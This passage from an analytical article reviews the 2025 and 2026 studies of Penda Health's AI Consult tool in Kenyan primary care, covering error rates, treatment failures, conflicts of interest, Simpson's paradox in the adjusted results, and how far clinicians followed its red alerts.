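A low left-in-red rate is also an ambiguous target, because clinicians can reach it by correcting real mistakes, following wrong alerts, or adding whatever words clear the alert. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long for clinicians with the tool and 490 for the others. Some of the extra text probably reflects more careful examinations, but the alert colours don't show how much.

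### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025, although the visits they list for the two groups add up to 39,579. Penda had randomly given the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic, and the analysis included 57 clinicians with it and 49 without it. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

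The main results cover the period after 1 March, once the coaching had begun.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month (95% confidence interval) | Reduction after 1 March (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

After 1 March, this amounted to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At that rate, clinicians spent about an extra hour for each diagnostic error they avoided, although they also avoided other kinds of error in that time.

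The first month is weak evidence about the acknowledgement because clinicians could not count on seeing the red alerts. It does show that installing the tool was not enough to produce a clear benefit.

OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician raters, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda, the two organisations that made the tool. The raters did not know which group a visit came from, which protects against some bias, but they saw only the notes. A fuller note can make a diagnosis look better supported even if the patient receives the same care. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

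Patients did not clearly benefit from the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had it said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer the calls.

### The 2026 trial: no clear effect on patients

The next study focused on patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

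The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included patients returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The result is consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

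The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), co-author Bilal Mateen says detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The tool again improved the notes. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they rated the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool (interval 1.28 to 2.36), while the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (interval 1.25 to 2.34). Better decisions may have had little effect on treatment failure because many illnesses in primary care clear up even when the treatment is not ideal.

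### Why the raw and adjusted results point in different directions

Slightly more patients had a treatment failure with the tool than without it. Michigan Public nevertheless reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures", a figure that comes from the adjusted odds ratio (1 − 0.77).

The reversal probably occurred because the trial randomised clinicians, not patients, and the two groups of clinicians saw very different numbers of patients at each clinic. At Kawangware, clinicians with the tool saw 329 of the trial's patients and those without it saw 24. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If clinicians with the tool worked more often at clinics where treatment fails more often, their overall failure rate would be higher even if the tool helped.

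Invented figures for two clinics illustrate this.

| Treatment failures | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with mostly mild illness | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 80 of 2,000 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic. The combined failure rate is still higher with the tool, because half of the patients seen with it attend the clinic with sicker patients, compared with a quarter of those seen without it. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic removes the distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic.

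In the actual trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. The adjusted result is therefore the better guide to the tool's effect, but it is too imprecise to rule out that the tool had no effect.

### What clinicians did after a red alert

The trial's most direct evidence about reliance comes from a review of 1,000 red alerts. Expert physicians judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

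The counts that Agweyu and colleagues give for each kind of response show where those unjustified decisions came from.

| How far the clinician followed the advice | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 180 | 15 |
| Partly | 86 | 487 |
| Not at all | 18 | 214 |

In 701 (98%) of the 716 unjustified decisions, clinicians followed the advice only partly or not at all. Since most of the advice was good, the main problem in these records was underreliance. The clearest candidates for overreliance are the other 15 decisions, in which clinicians followed the advice fully and the experts thought this was wrong.

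Clinicians had to acknowledge the model's advice, but they could still choose not to act on it. The experts could judge what clinicians did next only because the software had saved the record, the advice and the final notes.

The 71.6% figure probably overstates how often clinicians made a poor decision. The experts read the notes without meeting the patient, and a clinician may have had an unrecorded reason for ignoring advice, such as a patient who could not afford a test. "Partly" could also include clinicians who took the important step but left out a minor one. Advice can also be safe and appropriate but not very useful. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time, though they were seldom wrong.

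The trial did not add incentives or enforcement to make clinicians use the advice. Coaching and comparison with colleagues had coincided with a large fall in the left-in-red rate a few months earlier, so more of both might have reduced underreliance. A stricter stop, like the near hard stop on drug orders in Philadelphia, might also have reduced it. But either approach would have pressured clinicians to follow the 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts as well as the 918 good ones.

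Reviewing only red alerts also leaves out the cases where overreliance would be hardest to see. Penda added the green tick because clinicians were pausing to see whether a warning would appear. In the 2025 study, about one in five visits with a final green response on the diagnosis still had a diagnostic error. Neither study measured how often seeing a tick led clinicians to stop looking for errors.
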